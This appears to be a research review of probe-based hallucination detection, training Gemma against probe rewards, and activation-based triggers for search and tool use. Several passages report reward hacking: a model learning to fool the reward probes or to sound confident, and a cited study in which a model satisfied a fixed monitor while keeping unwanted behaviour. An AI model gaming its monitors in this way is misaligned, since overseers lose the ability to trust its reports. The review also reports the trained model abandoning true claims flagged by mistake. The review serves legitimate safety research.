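Here *x* is the residual stream vector near the top of the model, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In the phrase "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so training the probe to flag every token would be misleading. Training starts by scoring each token and gradually shifts to scoring only the highest-rated token in each detail. The probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no delay.

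For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe detected invented details in long answers with an AUROC of 0.87, which rose to 0.90 with LoRA adapters. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.71. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, however, the uncertainty of the next-token predictions (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92). Roy and colleagues also found that simple measures of output confidence detected errors better than probes in every model they tested with more than 410 million weights. The evidence for reading activations is therefore strongest for long answers.

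Even there, the better version catches only 72% of invented details when set to wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 15 invented details and 45 supported ones, it would catch about 11 and raise four or five false alarms. It can also miss errors that contain no invented detail, such as crediting a real scientist with a real prize that someone else won.

On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues used the warning signal to stop answers, replacing Llama 3.3 70B's answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. The remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones, a trade-off they consider impractical.

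A probe trained on one model's activations works almost as well when that model reads text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The probe therefore can't depend only on uncertainty in the model that wrote the text. Much of the signal seems to come from processing the claim, so one model can check another's output.

### Training the model to respond to an alarm

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, have the model repair its own flagged claims. Their team at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used Gemma 3 12B and the LongFact++ questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracted about five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used these labels to build probes, then trained Gemma in five steps:

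1. **Locate.** A small probe reads Gemma's activations and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. **Flag.** Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and raises an alarm at 0.7 or above.
3. **Respond.** In a separate prompt, Gemma sees the doubtful claim and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that does so.
4. **Score.** One probe estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. A different probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right thing. Both read the activations of the original Gemma, whose weights never change.
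5. **Update.** The researchers compare 32 responses to each flagged claim. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model rewarded equally for both might retract everything. Leaving out some upper and lower limits, the rewards are

correction: *p*₁

retraction: 0.65 × (*p*₂ − λ)

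where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probes' estimates that the response succeeds. The penalty λ starts at zero and grows while retractions make up more than 40% of responses. Suppose a correction has an estimated 40% chance of success and a retraction 80%. With λ at zero, the retraction earns 0.52 and the correction 0.40, so retracting pays better. Once λ reaches 0.2, the retraction earns only 0.39. The original Gemma also judges whether each response is readable and specific, and vague responses earn nothing.

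After training, the system scans each answer for the first flagged claim and samples 32 responses to it. It finds the most common choice among them, then picks the response that the matching probe rates highest. It inserts that response after the claim, and Gemma continues writing from there.

The researchers estimate that scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 updates, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini check every response. This comparison excludes the cost of labelling the claims and grading the responses used to build the probes, which would have been roughly $58,000 at the same price per search.

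### Where the 58% comes from

With the full system, Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations. The table shows how their counts add up, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original total removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Responses inserted during writing | 9.6 | 35% |
| Repaired claims subtracted, spoiled true claims added | 7.4 | 13% |

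The 10% is a side effect, because training rewarded Gemma only for its responses to flagged claims. Learning to correct claims apparently made it a little less likely to write false ones in the first place.

The largest part, 35%, comes from Gemma making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after an inserted response such as "actually, let me check that". Inserted responses had a similar effect on the untrained model, cutting its false claims from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer, although only about a fifth of its responses to genuine errors resolved them. Its total reduction was 31%, the same as the trained model achieved with monitoring but no inserted text. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the interruption itself. Inserting similar text after randomly chosen claims would show how much the probes' choice of claims matters.

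With inserted responses, Gemma's claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, but claims that Gemini did not mark false rose from about 46 to 49.5, so Gemma was not just making fewer claims. Some of the additional claims could be the corrections.

The final 13% comes from direct repair. The monitor caught about 5.4 of the remaining false claims per answer, or 56%. Gemma replaced 22% of those with accurate information (about 1.2 per answer), retracted 36% (about 1.9) and mishandled 42%. It also changed or retracted 0.9 true claims per answer that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Replacing false claims with accurate information accounts for only about seven of the 58 percentage points.

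The paper's counts imply a reduction of about 57% with one sampled response, so most of the system's benefit does not depend on sampling 32. Reinforcement learning matters more than the extra sampling, since ordinary fine-tuning on the graded responses gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

The probes also picked better responses than Gemma did by rating its own responses in words. When each method picked from 256 responses by the untrained model, the probes' picks resolved 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% for Gemma's. This is consistent with activations containing information that the model fails to express. But only the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of responses graded by Gemini.

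### One model as teacher and examiner

Gemini labelled the claims, graded the responses that trained the reward probes, and measured the final result. If Gemini tends to mark obscure true claims as false because a search finds nothing, the probes can learn the same mistake. Gemma could then avoid such claims and appear to hallucinate less.

Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but they report no error rate for these checks. Obeso and colleagues, who used a similar procedure with Claude, found that a human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a larger test with errors inserted into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

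Most claims are true, so if those rates applied to Gemini, about eight of the 17.5 claims it marked false per original answer would actually be true. Gemini's rate is probably lower, since the Goodfire team set aside claims with insufficient evidence and claims on which two checks disagreed. Having people or a different model grade the final answers would give a more independent estimate of the reduction.

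Gemini also compared whole answers from the original and trained models, with no inserted text, and chose the trained model's answer as better in 50.9% of 999 pairs. This is some evidence that training did not make the answers worse, but it comes from the same grader.

### Retractions that lose information

One answer stated that the European Commission blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the Commission blocked it in 2019. Gemma replied that it was not aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and told the user to check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, although the reply withdrew a mostly accurate fact without giving the right year.

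Some responses graded as fixed also lose detail. One of Gemma's medical answers used an invented traffic accident at a particular motorway exit as an example of severe blood loss. The correction replaced the accident with general causes, which is clearly an improvement, but a user who wanted a real case still doesn't have one.

The losses are worse when the original claim was true. Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, depending on the run. After training, it maintained almost none, because maintaining a claim earns no reward. The researchers also built the reward probes only from responses to claims that Gemini had marked false, so the probes had no examples of responses that wrongly abandoned a true claim. The trained model has learned to act on the flag rather than check the claim. An obvious remedy would be to add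 true claims to the training set and reward the model for maintaining them.

A bad retraction can also lead to more retractions. In about 3% of answers, Gemma rejected the premise of the user's question and then repeatedly interrupted its own answer. One answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, began with a valid correction. Gemma later generated a claim that it had never heard of the case and repeatedly withdrew what it wrote next.

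### Whether the probe keeps tracking the truth

Reinforcement learning can exploit any flaw in the reward. If the probes respond to confident phrasing as well as to accuracy, Gemma could learn to sound confident. The lie detector examined in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) relied partly on such spurious correlations.

Prasad and colleagues reduce the risk that Gemma learns to fool the reward probes by running them on the original Gemma. The model in training can't raise its score by changing its own activations, and has to write text that produces the right activations in the original model. By Gemini's grading, without inserted text and with one response per claim, the share of caught errors that Gemma fixed rose from 4% to 17% over the 360 updates, and the share it retracted rose from 13% to 36%. If Gemma had only been learning to fool the probes,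 these shares should not have risen so much. Grading with Gemini can't reveal errors that the probes learned from Gemini, though, and with longer training Gemma might still learn to exploit weaknesses in the probes.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how such training can fail. In experiments on harmful requests, a fixed probe read the model's activations as they changed during training. The model learned to satisfy the probe completely but kept much of the unwanted behaviour. Its behaviour improved when the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed.

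They also applied the updated probes to honesty in Qwen3 14B. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Newly trained probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model that contradicts its beliefs is lying rather than misremembering, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucination. The fixed probe's failure also does not apply directly to Gemma, because the Goodfire team kept both the probe and the model it reads fixed.

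### Looking the answer up

Gemma could fix only 22% of its detected errors, partly because it had to rely on the facts stored in its weights. A retrieved document could supply facts that the weights lack. Huang sees the same limit in methods in which a model questions its own draft, since both the questions and the answers draw on the knowledge that produced the error.

Retrieval can also fail. The search may find an outdated page, or the model may ignore a good one. Pages that agree may all be copied from one article. In multi-step questions, a wrong name at an intermediate step can make every later search look up the wrong person. Labelling each passage with its source might help a model use the more reliable ones. In an experiment that Huang cites, these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA.

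Searching every time can therefore do harm as well as waste money. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets. For triggered search, it shows the result from whichever of five uncertainty measures did best on each dataset, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

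| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Triggered search | Searches per question when triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.58 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |

On TriviaQA, triggered search was the most accurate option and used about one search for every five questions. But it beat never searching by only seven questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the model could answer so few questions without searching that the trigger fired almost every time and saved almost no searches.

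These measures use the model's output probabilities or the similarity of its repeated answers. A good signal does not guarantee a good answer if the rest of the system uses it poorly. SeaKR, a method that reads internal states, was good at recognising which simple questions the model could answer, but its accuracy on Natural Questions was only 40.6%, lower than with no searching at all, and it ran the model 14.6 times per question.

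### A cheaper trigger from the activations

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, use a much simpler design. They had six open models, with up to 70 billion weights, attempt 900 tasks without tools and recorded which tasks each model failed. They then trained a linear probe to predict failure from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Its AUROC on new tasks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

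When the probe predicts failure, the system starts the model's reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." Otherwise, it starts with a sentence saying the model can solve the task directly. The model continues from there and can still override the suggestion. On average, this removed 38% of tool calls, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and added less than a millisecond of computation per task. On a separate set of search tasks, it cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

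Telling the models to use tools sparingly worked less well. It removed a similar share of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped tools on tasks they could not do without them.

The benchmark is fairly easy for the probe. Its hard factual questions are about invented people and events, so no model can answer them, while its easy ones are about facts such as the capital of France. A question about a real but obscure person's birthday falls between the two in difficulty. On the medium tasks, where models sometimes succeed, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91.

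A trigger could also distinguish missing facts from conflicting ones. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose one probe that estimates how often a fact appeared in the training text and another that estimates how strongly different versions of it compete. A question about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small football club, would trigger a search, while the same question about Chelsea, whose many past coaches all appear in the training text, would trigger more reasoning. They have not yet tested these probes. In preliminary experiments with Llama 2 7B, they instead used output uncertainty to trigger searches, which raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 4.7 to 5.9 points over never searching and by 2.1 to 3.3 points over always searching.

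Other triggers need no access to activations. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) asks the model to state its confidence, which reduces searches but not tokens, because the model has to write a provisional answer first. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics from the training text, and searches when a name is rare in that text or when an answer links two things that never appear together in it. This could catch a false birthday even if the model is confident, but few developers publish their training text.

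Some recent commercial models may not need an added trigger. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of questions beyond their knowledge and on only 1% of questions they could already answer. Searching raised their accuracy on the harder questions to 83%. Mistral Small rarely searched even when it didn't know the answer, so a probe would help it more.

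In most of these experiments, the decision whether to search is made once per question. In long answers, the Goodfire monitor could be used to make it for each claim. In the original Gemma's answers, the monitor flagged an average of about a dozen of the roughly 64 claims per answer, including 11 of the 17.5 false ones. Looking up only the flagged claims would take about a fifth as many searches as checking every claim. The search results would also give Gemma a source for its corrections and a reason to keep a true claim, but the monitor would still miss six or seven false claims per answer.
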